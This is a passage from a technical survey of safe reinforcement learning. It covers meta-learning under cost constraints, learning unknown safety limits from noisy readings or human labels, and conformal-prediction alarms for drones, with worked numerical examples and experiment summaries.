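$$1 - 26\delta - 9\delta\ln C.$$

If $C = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is only 53%. Raising it to 95% requires a $\delta$ of just over 0.001, and training then starts with about 41 million environments. Drawing that many is easy if an environment is only a setting in a simulator, but the selection step also compares every pair of them. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, so a real application might need far fewer environments.

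Stage 3 may be computationally hard. Kitamura and colleagues' hardness result suggests that finding one policy that is feasible under several sets of dynamics can be intractable, at least when several costs must be limited. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a subroutine that finds such a policy and leave open how to build it in general.

### Testing: shift gradually from the safe policy to a better one

In the new environment, the agent starts with the entry on its list that has the highest predicted reward. Call that entry's policy the candidate, $\pi_l$. It may be unsafe here, so the agent runs a mixture,

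$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l,$$

with the weight $\alpha$ at zero to begin with. After every episode, the agent compares the average reward and cost so far with the predictions for that mixture. If either differs by more than chance and the training errors can explain, the agent discards the entry, moves to the next most promising one and resets $\alpha$ to zero. If the predictions hold up for long enough, it raises $\alpha$.

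The comparison is informative even while $\alpha$ is zero, because the safe policy also earns different amounts in different environments. The agent can therefore rule out some entries without trying their policies.

The agent loses little by trying the entry with the highest predicted reward first. The list almost certainly contains an entry close to the true environment, and the test is lenient enough that this entry survives. The highest remaining prediction is therefore never much below the best achievable reward. If the candidate mixture performs as predicted, the agent is moving toward a near-optimal policy; otherwise, it eliminates that entry from the list.

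How fast $\alpha$ can rise depends on the margin. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy can exceed the limit by at most 10. If $\pi_s$ has a predicted margin of 1, the agent first runs $\pi_s$ alone until it is confident that the real margin is at least 0.5. It can then set $\alpha$ to $1/21$, because even the worst candidate would add an expected excess of $10/21$, which is offset by the expected margin of at least $\frac{20}{21}\times 0.5 = \frac{10}{21}$ from $\pi_s$.

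Each later stage gives a better bound on how bad the candidate could be, which justifies a higher weight. If training errors are negligible, the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ grows by half from one stage to the next. Stages also get longer if the candidate uses up the whole limit, as the best policy often does, because the mixture then has less room and the agent must measure it more precisely. For a planned test of a million episodes with $\delta = 0.01$, the formulas give:

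| Stage | Weight of the candidate | Episodes in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63,000 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 70,000 |
| 2 | 7.0% | 73,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 100,000 |
| 8 | 46% | 218,000 |

If the agent picked the right entry first, it would be running the candidate 56% of the time by the end of the million episodes. It returns to stage 0 each time it has to discard a wrong entry.

### How finely the list must cover the environments

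The safety proof requires the distance $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with the margin:

$$(8L+18)\,\varepsilon \le \xi, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If two environments are $\varepsilon$ apart, the expected total reward or cost of any policy differs between them by at most $L\varepsilon$. The part of $L$ with $(1-\gamma)^2$ comes from the transition probabilities, because a small change in where the agent goes at one step affects every later step.

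For $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 10 + 180 = 190$ and $8L + 18 = 1{,}538$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at most $\xi/1538$. The safe policy then loses at most $190/1538$, or about 12%, of its margin in a new environment that the list covers.

Meeting the condition exactly is enough for safety but not for a good policy. The weight on the candidate can never rise above

$$1 - \frac{(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{\xi},$$

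if $\pi_s$ has a predicted margin of exactly $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = \xi/1538$ this ceiling is 50%, so the agent would run the cautious policy in half of all episodes forever. To let the weight reach 99%, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $\xi/77{,}000$, which makes the list correspondingly longer.

### A safe mixture can contain unsafe episodes

The agent draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The proof depends on this because it makes the mixture's expected cost equal to the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. That equality is not guaranteed if the agent switches between the policies within an episode, since it could then reach states that neither policy would reach alone.

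The guarantee of safe exploration therefore holds on average over the draw. In stage 1 of the example, about 3,300 of the 70,000 episodes, or 1 in 21, follow the untested candidate from start to finish. If the candidate is the worst possible policy for this environment, its expected cost in each of those episodes exceeds the limit by 10. The mixture is still feasible because the safe policy stays far enough below the limit in the other episodes.

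An average of this kind may be acceptable for pollution or energy use, but it offers little protection when one bad episode can destroy the robot. If the agent knew the dynamics of the new environment, it could turn the mixture into a single policy with the same occupancy measure. It doesn't know them, and the expected cost would be the same anyway.

### When training saves data

Now let $\varepsilon$ stand for the reward shortfall that the user will accept. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the amount of data that the agent needs in the new environment is of order

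$$\frac{C_\rho}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}, \qquad \rho = \xi\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3,$$

where $C_\rho$ is the covering number for balls of radius $\rho$.

The margin $\xi$ appears in both parts of the formula. A small margin lengthens every stage of the test, because the agent must measure costs more precisely. It also makes the best reward more sensitive to small errors. If a policy exceeds the limit by a small amount $x$, the agent can compensate by running the safe policy in roughly a fraction $x/\xi$ of episodes, and the safe policy might earn up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ less. If the margin is a tenth as large, the same error can therefore reduce the reward by ten times as much, so the list has to be finer.

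If environments are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, halving $\rho$ multiplies $C_\rho$ by $2^d$. Halving the margin multiplies the data needed by 8 in one dimension and by 256 in six.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the best method of the same kind that has no training phase, which needs data of order

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

With training, the amount of data needed depends on how varied the environments are instead of how large each one is. On a seven-by-seven grid with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, training saves data if $C_\rho$ is below about 96,000, ignoring constants. With $\xi = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\rho$ is 0.0001, and covering an interval of length 1 takes 5,000 balls of that radius. In one dimension, training therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 19. In two dimensions, the cover needs around 25 million balls, so the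 agent would do better to start from $\pi_s$ and ignore the rest of its training.

A concentrated distribution is much more favourable. If one parameter follows a bell curve, the covering number is proportional to the curve's width.

No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The proof constructs a family of environments that are identical except for one transition probability, which is slightly higher at a different place in each. The agent has to check every place, so the data it needs grow with the number of environments. The resulting lower bound matches the formula for $C_\rho$ up to logarithmic factors. It holds even if the agent can sample any state and action from a simulator of the new environment and only its final policy has to be feasible. In this worst case, exploring safely therefore requires almost no extra data, provided the agent already has $\pi_s$.

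### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards in the third and fifth columns. Entering a hazard incurs a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 1.5. The agent receives a reward of 10 for each step at the goal. The environments differ only in their noise, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, with a distribution centred on 0.3. At low noise, the best policy takes a shortcut down the fourth column, between the hazards. At higher noise, it takes a longer route along the edge of the grid.

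One experiment compared the new method with three baselines in ten newly drawn environments. One baseline was an earlier meta-learning method by Xu and Zhu, and the other two, DOPE+ and LB-SGD, learn safely without a training phase. All four methods started from the same safe policy and explored safely. The new method's regret, its total reward shortfall against the best feasible policy, was about half that of the best baseline.

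This problem suits the method unusually well. Only one parameter varies, so the covering number is small and comparing two environments means comparing two numbers. The grid is also small enough for linear programming to find each environment's optimal policy exactly. Finding $\pi_s$ was easy too, because any policy that is safe at the highest noise level, 0.5, is also safe at all lower levels. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore used the best policy for 0.5. Most families of environments have no single worst member of this kind, as the robot on the ridge illustrates. The best policy for 0.5 may also reach the limit at that level, leaving none of the margin that the theorem requires there, though it probably has some margin at the more typical levels around 0.3.

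Here too, a policy can count as safe and still sometimes enter a hazard. Entering one five steps after the start has a cost of 5.9 after discounting, so a policy could do this in a quarter of its episodes and still meet the limit.

### Small steps from a safe starting policy

The baseline from Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, keeps no list of environments. Training produces one starting policy, which must meet the limits in every task of the distribution, and which training chooses for the reward that it leads to after one step of adaptation. In the new task, the agent then improves the policy in a series of small steps. With a single cost, each step is

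$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - v\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost. The multiplier $v$ is the weight on the constraint, as in EPO, while $\eta$ now keeps the step small instead of serving as a tolerance. Actions become more likely when $A_r(s,a) > v A_c(s,a)$. The agent only has to solve for $v$, which takes little computation. Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than earlier methods.

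If the starting policy is safe and the steps are small enough, each new policy is safe and earns at least as much as the one before. Because the steps are small, the agent never runs a policy very different from one it has already tried. But the formula uses the new task's advantages, which in practice the agent must estimate from experience, and errors in the estimates can undermine the guarantee.

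Training can also allow the starting policy a tolerance, and Xu and Zhu make the resulting trade-off explicit. With zero tolerance, the adapted policies strictly meet the limits, but their reward is guaranteed only relative to the best policy that stays a certain distance below the limits. With the largest tolerance, the guarantee is relative to the true optimum, but the policies may exceed the limits by that same distance. The distance grows with the spread of the tasks, so a diverse set of tasks weakens the guarantee in both cases. It also contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 360 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

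Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, three in locomotion and three in collision avoidance, and report strict compliance with the safety limits. Other groups have had less success. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that it earned higher rewards on two running robots but did not reduce violations. It was safe in the gridworld, but Ni and Kamgarpour gave it a safe starting policy there. Plausibly, the small steps work, and the difficult part is training a neural network to be safe in every task at the outset. Competitors ran both comparisons, and methods often do worse when other researchers run them as baselines, so the matter is open.

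### Adapting without changing the network

Moeini and colleagues instead keep the agent's neural network fixed after training. The network receives the history of the agent's states, actions, rewards and costs in the new environment as input, and the agent's behaviour changes as that history grows. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One advantage is that a robot in the field doesn't have to retrain the network.

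SCARED trains the network on many CMDPs, in runs of several episodes each. It maximizes the total reward over all the episodes while keeping the expected cost of each episode within a budget $\delta$. The policy also takes the remaining budget as an input, so a user can choose a different budget later without retraining.

A separate multiplier for each episode made training unstable, because the multipliers for later episodes received fewer updates. SCARED uses a single multiplier $\lambda$ and charges only for episodes that go over budget:

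$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k G_k\right] - \lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}_k]-\delta\big),$$

where $G_k$ is the total reward in episode $k$. With a budget of 10, two episodes with expected costs of 14 and 6 incur a penalty of $4\lambda$. Without the maximum, the saving in one would cancel the excess in the other. The multiplier itself rises as long as the worst episode is over budget.

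Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy is optimal and meets the limit in every episode, on average, but they don't prove that it converges. Training can enforce the limits only in the environments it uses, so the evidence for safety in new environments is experimental.

Moeini and colleagues designed their experiments to be hard to pass by interpolation. Earlier tests of in-context learning often scattered goals over the whole map and held some locations back, so the test goals lay among the training goals. Moeini and colleagues instead placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. In one task, the agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid with, for example, 25 hidden obstacles, and can sense only its own position. Two other tasks use simulated robots in a similar arena, and two more test running robots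 at target speeds they did not train on.

In all of these tasks, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell from one episode to the next. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and with a larger budget SCARED took more risks and earned more reward. A comparison network trained to imitate the training histories of an existing safe algorithm did reasonably well on the grid, but on one running robot its cost rose as its reward fell.

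These results go beyond Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee and the scenario bounds for the drone, which apply only to environments from the training distribution. But SCARED learns where an obstacle is by running into it. The grid experiments allowed between 1 and 10 collisions per episode, and if none were allowed, the agent would have no safe way to locate the obstacles. Moeini and colleagues recommend combining the method with human oversight and other safeguards.

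### Safety at every step, given what the agent believes

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) replaces the limit on an expected total with the stricter requirement that, with high probability, the agent stay safe in every state it visits. Whether the agent can stay safe depends on its beliefs about the task as well as its physical state.

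A robot's safety depends on its beliefs about the environment as well as its position. At a fork where ice covers either the left or the right branch with equal probability, a robot that chooses immediately has a 50% chance of staying off the ice. If it can look first, the chance rises to 100%.

Let $s$ be the combination of physical state and belief, and let $g(s)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it is not. The safety value of an action $a$ is then

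$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\,g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ includes the belief after the next observation. This is the probability of staying safe, under the best later actions, in an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, a given policy's safety value approaches its probability of staying safe forever. For any lower value, distant dangers count for less. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a certain accident 500 steps ahead reduces the safety value by only 0.7%.

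The algorithm trains one policy for reward, another only for safety, and a network that estimates the safety value. When the reward policy selects an action whose estimated safety value is below a threshold close to 1, the algorithm uses the safety policy's action instead. It can therefore switch policies at any step, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour's agent follows one policy for a whole episode.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one experiment, the robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half of the targets were unsafe. The robot trained on 100 targets and was then tested on 30 new ones. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method, earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. Adding a conventional CMDP penalty to PEARL reduced the violations, but not to near zero. The new algorithm kept violations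 near zero, earning as much reward as PEARL when the target was safe and less when it was unsafe.

Li and colleagues did not compare their method with earlier optimisation-based ones, including Xu and Zhu's, because they could not get those to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of experience. Their theory assumes exact beliefs over a finite set of tasks, but their algorithm approximates both the beliefs and the safety values with neural networks. If the network overestimates an action's safety, the filter lets the action through, and no theorem bounds how often this happens. The results also come from only one simulated robot and three random seeds. Slightly exceeding a speed limit is also easier to recover from than walking off a ridge, because the robot can slow down again.

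## Learning an unknown limit from safety feedback

When a robot arm picks up a parcel of unknown weight, the speed at which the parcel would slip is also unknown. Even with a perfect model of the arm's motors, the controller can find this limit only by moving the arm, and the force readings are noisy.

Suppose the parcel weighs $\theta$ kilograms, the arm accelerates it at $x$ metres per second squared, and the grip holds as long as the force $\theta x$ is at most 0.5 newtons. The designer knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 2. The grip holds for $x$ up to 0.25 if the parcel weighs 2 kg, and up to 1 if it weighs 0.5 kg. So any $x$ up to 0.25 is certainly safe, and any $x$ between 0.25 and 1 might not be. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every plausible $\theta$, and the optimistic set contains those that are safe under at least one.

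Suppose the true weight is 1 kg and each force reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The arm makes 16 moves at $x = 0.25$. Dividing a reading by 0.25 gives an estimate of the weight with a standard deviation of 0.4, and averaging 16 of these estimates reduces it to 0.1. If the average is 1, then $\theta \le 1.25$ with more than 99% confidence, so $x$ may rise to $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. A reading at 0.4 also gives as much information about the weight as about two and a half readings at 0.25, because the force is larger relative to the noise.

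### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Based on the data, $\theta$ also seems to be at least 0.75, so for the arm's next move, accelerations up to 0.67 might be safe (the optimistic set), but only those up to 0.4 certainly are (the pessimistic set). Most methods for this problem use the optimistic set to choose a target and the pessimistic set to choose an action. SI-CRL, by contrast, used optimistic estimates of the limits as well, which matters less for an algorithm that learns only from existing records.

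*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives a reason for a robot that does not know its own dynamics to plan optimistically. If the robot starts an optimistic plan and moves as predicted, it reaches the informative states it was heading for. If it does not move as predicted, it learns about its dynamics from the discrepancy. The pessimistic check keeps the robot safe in both cases.

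Vignola and colleagues point out, however, that if an agent always chooses the most rewarding policy it knows to be safe, the set of policies known to be safe may stop growing before it includes the best one. Imagine an agent with two safe actions, A and B. A earns 1 and reveals nothing, while B earns nothing but reveals whether a third action, worth 2, is safe. An agent that always takes the most rewarding safe action will choose A forever. Vignola and colleagues therefore require each episode's policy to gather a minimum amount of information, so that the agent explores only when the most rewarding policy would reveal too little.

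### Why the learner needs a safe action to start from

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) describes a case in which the only action known to be safe is zero, and zero lies exactly on the limit. A small step in any direction might be unsafe, so the learner has to keep choosing zero. Because the constraint is linear, its value at zero is zero whatever the unknown coefficients are. The feedback is therefore pure noise, and the learner gains no information about the constraint however many rounds it plays.

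Doing nothing is a better starting point if it leaves a margin and if a small departure can do only limited harm. The arm at rest is 0.5 newtons below its limit, and because $\theta$ is at most 2, an acceleration of 0.25 uses up no more than that margin. Without an upper bound on $\theta$, no movement could be guaranteed safe. A CMDP already has such a bound because each step has a maximum cost. An agent with a strictly safe policy can therefore safely mix in a little of an untested one, as in Ni and Kamgarpour's method.

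Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) remark in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Where none exists, the designer can train a cautious policy on old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this by penalizing reward and cost wherever the learned model is uncertain. On a real robot, its algorithm, SOOPER, then improved on the cautious policy while satisfying the constraint throughout.

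### Turning an optimistic action into a safe one

Sridharan and Yoo study the problem in rounds. In each round the learner picks an action, finds out how much loss every action would have brought, and receives a noisy reading of the constraint for the action it took. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action that would have been safe in every round. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

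1. Keep every constraint function that fits the readings so far.
2. Work out the optimistic and pessimistic sets from those functions.
3. Let a standard learning algorithm choose an action from the optimistic set, as if everything in it were safe.
4. Convert that choice into an action from the pessimistic set.
5. Take the converted action and record the new reading.

The optimistic set almost certainly contains every truly safe action, so the choice in step 3 performs well over time. The difficulty is in step 4, where a careless conversion could lose a lot of reward without providing any new information.

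For linear constraints, the learner converts the chosen action by scaling it down just enough to bring it into the pessimistic set. If the chosen acceleration for the arm is 0.67, the learner multiplies it by 0.6, and the arm accelerates at about 0.4.

To measure how good a conversion is, Sridharan and Yoo define

$$V_\kappa = \ell(a) - \ell(\tilde a) - \kappa\,\Delta(a),$$

where $\tilde a$ is the optimistic action, $a$ is its safe replacement and $\ell$ is the loss, taken at its least favourable. $\Delta(a)$ is the largest disagreement about $a$ among the constraint functions that still fit the data. If $V_\kappa$ is zero or less, the loss from caution is at most $\kappa$ times this disagreement. Caution is then expensive only when the learner is uncertain about the action it takes, and in that case the reading will probably teach it something.

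Suppose the arm's loss rises by 1 for each unit of acceleration it gives up. Moving from 0.67 to 0.4 then loses 0.27. With $\theta$ between 0.75 and 1.25, the predicted forces at 0.4 range from 0.3 to 0.5, a disagreement of 0.2. The ratio of loss to disagreement is 1.33. At the start, the arm had to give up 0.75 and the disagreement was 0.375, a ratio of 2. In general, the ratio is 1 divided by the lowest plausible weight, so it never exceeds 2, and $\kappa = 2$ works in every round.

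The total disagreement over all rounds is limited, because each surprising reading rules out some functions. How many surprises are possible depends on the eluder dimension $D$, roughly the longest sequence of actions in which each could still surprise a learner who had seen all the earlier ones. Apart from constants and the regret of the learning algorithm in step 3, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\lesssim\; \kappa\sqrt{R\,D\,T},$$

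where $T$ is the number of rounds and $R$ is the total squared error in predicting the constraint. With $d$ unknown coefficients, $R$ and $D$ are both of order $d$, ignoring logarithms. If all actions of size up to $b$ are safe to begin with, $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/b$, and the regret is of order

$$\frac{d}{b}\sqrt{T}.$$

Doubling the size of the initial safe set halves the bound. The bound goes to infinity as $b$ approaches zero, because a learner with $b = 0$ cannot leave its starting point.

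With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the regret bound holds and every action in all $T$ rounds is safe. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) presented an earlier method that was also safe in every round, but its regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. That method first explored around a safe baseline action and only then pursued reward. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson et al., 2025) also improved on the $T^{2/3}$ rate for fixed linear constraints.

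### One unknown function can hold infinitely many constraints

For $m$ separate linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo's bound is $m$ times as large, so it is useless if $m$ is infinite. Their general algorithm offers another way to handle many constraints. In each round the learner first sees a context, such as the day's weather, and the constraint function depends on both the action and the context. There can be infinitely many contexts, each with its own limit, but all the limits come from one unknown function, so what the learner finds out on a windy day also helps it on a calm one. If a good conversion exists, the bound depends on how complicated that function can be instead of on the number of contexts.

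The condition on the initial safe actions becomes stricter, because they must be safe in every context. Ni and Kamgarpour require the same of their safe policy. The learner is also compared only with the best single action that is safe in all the contexts it met, which may be much worse than the best action for each context.

In some problems, $V_\kappa$ stays above zero on average under every conversion. Sridharan and Yoo prove that no algorithm that is safe in every round can then bring its average regret down to zero. In such a problem, the learner can get stuck in a group of safe actions that excludes the best safe action. However precisely it measures the constraint for the actions in the group, it cannot certify any action outside it. The agent with actions A and B would be in this position if B did not exist.

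For general constraints, the theory shows that a suitable algorithm exists but not how to compute one. The explicit algorithm is for linear losses and linear constraints. The theory also assumes that an action has no effect on later rounds, whereas a robot's move changes where it is next. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies a similar idea to a linear system whose state depends on past actions. It blends an optimistic choice with a known safe one until the blend falls inside the pessimistic set.

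### SPOT: when the threshold itself is random

In a CMDP, the agent may be able to measure its costs without knowing the threshold it has to meet. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a foreign country with different traffic laws. In the paper's model, the agent receives the reward, the constrained quantity, and a noisy sample of the threshold for the current state and action at each step. The thresholds are minimums, such as a required distance from other cars.

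Zuo and He's algorithm, SPOT, estimates each threshold by averaging samples from a window of recent episodes. The window covers a fixed share of all episodes so far, so it grows during training. A short window lets the estimate follow a changing threshold but discards data. Using half the episodes instead of all of them makes the window-dependent part of the error bound about 41% larger. Zuo and He intend SPOT to handle drifting thresholds, but their convergence theorem compares the estimate with a fixed mean.

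SPOT then adds a confidence margin to the estimate to get a pessimistic threshold, which is probably stricter than the real one, or subtracts the margin to get an optimistic threshold, which is probably looser. A user can also choose a blend of the two. The rest of SPOT is the same kind of Lagrangian method that EPO uses for training.

In both modes, the regret and the total violation over $T$ episodes grow as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for algorithms that know the thresholds in advance. If the constant were 1, the total violation would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

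The pessimistic mode does not prevent violations during learning either. SPOT is pessimistic only about the threshold and uses optimistic estimates of the constrained quantity and the transitions. It also starts with a policy that picks actions at random and a multiplier of zero, so safety has no influence on its actions at first. An operator could reasonably train this way in a simulator, but not in real traffic.

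### Totals in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones

SPOT's bound on total violation lets surpluses cancel shortfalls, so it can hold even when many policies are unsafe. Suppose an algorithm alternates for 100 episodes between a policy that misses the threshold by 5 and one that exceeds it by 5. The total violation is zero, although the policy was unsafe in half the episodes. If only the shortfalls count, the total is 250. Stradi and colleagues call such cancellation unreasonable in practice, since avoiding a collision today does not "repair" yesterday's crash.

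Sridharan and Yoo show that the problem is much easier when only the total violation over the long run matters. The learner can skip the conversion in step 4 and take the optimistic actions directly, and its total violation still grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It also doesn't need to start from a safe action. The arm would start with an acceleration of 1, which puts a force of 1 newton on a 1 kg parcel, twice what the grip can hold. It would drop the parcel on the first move, even though its average violation would approach zero over many rounds.

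Stradi and colleagues count only the excess over the limit and distinguish three levels of safety, each with its own algorithm:

| Guarantee | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Some feasible policy exists |
| Total excess never passes a fixed amount | Some policy satisfies the limits with a margin |
| No excess in any episode | The agent knows such a policy and its costs |

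The algorithm for the strictest level mixes an optimistic policy with the known safe one, much as Ni and Kamgarpour's does. For the middle level, the agent must first find a safe policy. One learner tries to reduce violations while another keeps selecting the constraint that the first violates most. The agent violates constraints during this phase, but the phase's length does not depend on how long the agent will run afterwards. The agent then proceeds as if it had known the safe policy from the start.

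*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the last requirement in the table. The agent must still know a strictly safe policy but no longer needs to know that policy's cost.

All of these results require giving up some reward. Stradi and colleagues prove that if the total excess grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the regret bound must depend on the safety margin, and a small margin slows learning. Even at the strictest level, the limit applies only to expected cost.

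### Learning the numbers in a safety rule

So far the learner has received a numerical reading of the constraint. People often cannot supply a number but can tell whether a run looked safe. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) uses these safe-or-unsafe labels to learn a policy and the constraint together. It expresses the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. The designer supplies a template, such as "the robot's position must always stay between $a$ and $b$", and the algorithm must find $a$ and $b$.

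It starts from ten safe and ten unsafe runs and goes through the following loop:

1. Search for the numbers that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.
2. Train a policy that maximizes reward, with a cost of 1 for every step that breaks the resulting rule.
3. Run the policy 50 times and have an expert label each run as safe or unsafe.
4. Stop if enough of the runs are safe. Otherwise add them to the data and start again.

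Yifru and Baheri tested this on three simulated tasks and stopped when 90% of the runs were safe, or 75% in the hardest task. The last three columns give the number of steps per episode that broke the true rule at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Unknown numbers | Rounds | No constraint | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 9 | 390 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
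| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 17 | 49 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Running under a speed limit | 1 | 6 | 958 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The learned rules prevented most violations in the first and third tasks. In the hazard task, the policy still broke the true rule about five times as often as a policy trained on the true rule. One learned hazard was 0.6 units from its real position, and each hazard has a radius of only 0.4. The task took 870 labels, including the first 20.

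In the running task, the true speed limit was 3.21 and the learned one was 3.35, yet the learned rule classified every labelled run correctly. This is possible only if no labelled run had a top speed between the two limits. A later policy that runs right up to the learned limit would be unsafe, and the method would detect this only through the next round of labels.

The labeller must be able to judge a whole run, and some runs must be unsafe, so in practice the unsafe runs have to come from a simulator or records of past accidents. In the experiments, a program labelled the runs by checking them against the true rule, so the labels contained no human errors. The designer must also know the form of the rule, and Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

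### A warning system from a stop button

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) uses no template. A person watches a robot, usually in simulation, and stops it when it becomes unsafe. This takes much less work than conveying a constraint by demonstrating the task correctly. Each stop records the robot's state at that moment as an "error state". The robot later raises an alarm whenever it comes within a distance $r$ of any recorded error state.

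Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing $r$. It extends the ranking argument about random ceilings from the scenario approach: a new score from the same source as $N$ old ones ranks among the $k$ lowest with probability $k/(N+1)$. To catch at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new cases, we set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest old score, with

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

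where the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 5% and 19 examples, $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 examples, $k$ would also be 19, and there is no nineteenth score. In general, $\varepsilon$ cannot be lower than $1/(N+1)$, so a 1% miss rate needs at least 99 examples.

Here the score of an error state is its distance from the nearest other error state. With 19 examples and a 5% miss rate, the most isolated error state determines $r$, so a single unusual failure can make the robot raise the alarm over a wide area.

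Conformal methods usually set some examples aside for calibration, which is wasteful if there are only 20 or 30. Feldman and colleagues prove that their method can use every error state both to draw the region and to calibrate it. The ranking argument strictly requires including the new state when computing the old states' distances, but leaving it out makes the method more cautious. An extra point can only bring an old state's nearest neighbour closer, so without it the distances, and therefore the threshold, are slightly too large.

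### What the miss rate guarantees

By the theorem, the robot reaches the stopping point without an alarm in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs that the person would have stopped. If the policy becomes unsafe in a share $\beta$ of all runs, at most a share $\varepsilon\beta$ become unsafe without warning. The guarantee holds for any number of state dimensions and any distance measure. A bad distance measure leads to false alarms instead of misses.

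An alarm counts even if it comes at the same state where the person would have pressed the button, but a warning on impact is of little use to a drone. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest stopping runs early, when a collision looks imminent, or marking a state from several steps before the failure.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of examples a designer might have collected, so a particular warning system can miss more. The simple formula from the scenario approach gives a rough estimate of this risk, although it strictly applies only when the designer calibrates on separate examples. With 19 such examples, the system has a chance of $0.95^{19}$, or about 38%, of missing more than 5% of failures. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 90 examples.

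### Testing the alarms and avoiding the danger

The first experiment used a simulated quadcopter that planned a short way ahead at every step. Its planner had no information about four pillars in the room, and the quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues used 25 crashes and the accompanying safe flights to build a warning system with a permitted miss rate of 20%. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 new flights that ended at the first alarm.

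To reduce false alarms, this system compared the distance to the nearest error state with the distance to the nearest safe one. Over 20 repetitions, it separated safe from unsafe flights better than a neural network or a support vector machine trained on the same data, and about as well as the best random forest.

In the second experiment, a neural network steered a quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. With 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights as examples, the average miss rate stayed below the permitted level for every setting. A simple statistical compression of the images gave the best results, outperforming CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

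An alarm alone doesn't get the drone to its goal. Making the planner treat the warning region as an obstacle lowered the collision rate only from 52% to 32% in the first test room. The warning region covers where the original policy fails. A policy that avoids the region fails elsewhere, in this case mostly near the corners of the pillars, and no labelled example covers those failures.

Feldman and colleagues got better results by following the original policy until its plan enters the warning region. The drone then steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight and returns to the original policy when the danger has passed. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, this reduced the collision rate to 14% over 50 flights. If missed alarms were the only cause of crashes, the rate would be at most $0.1 \times 0.52$, or about 5%. The method came close to this figure over repeated trials with new data,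 but no theorem guarantees it, because a drone can still crash after an alarm.

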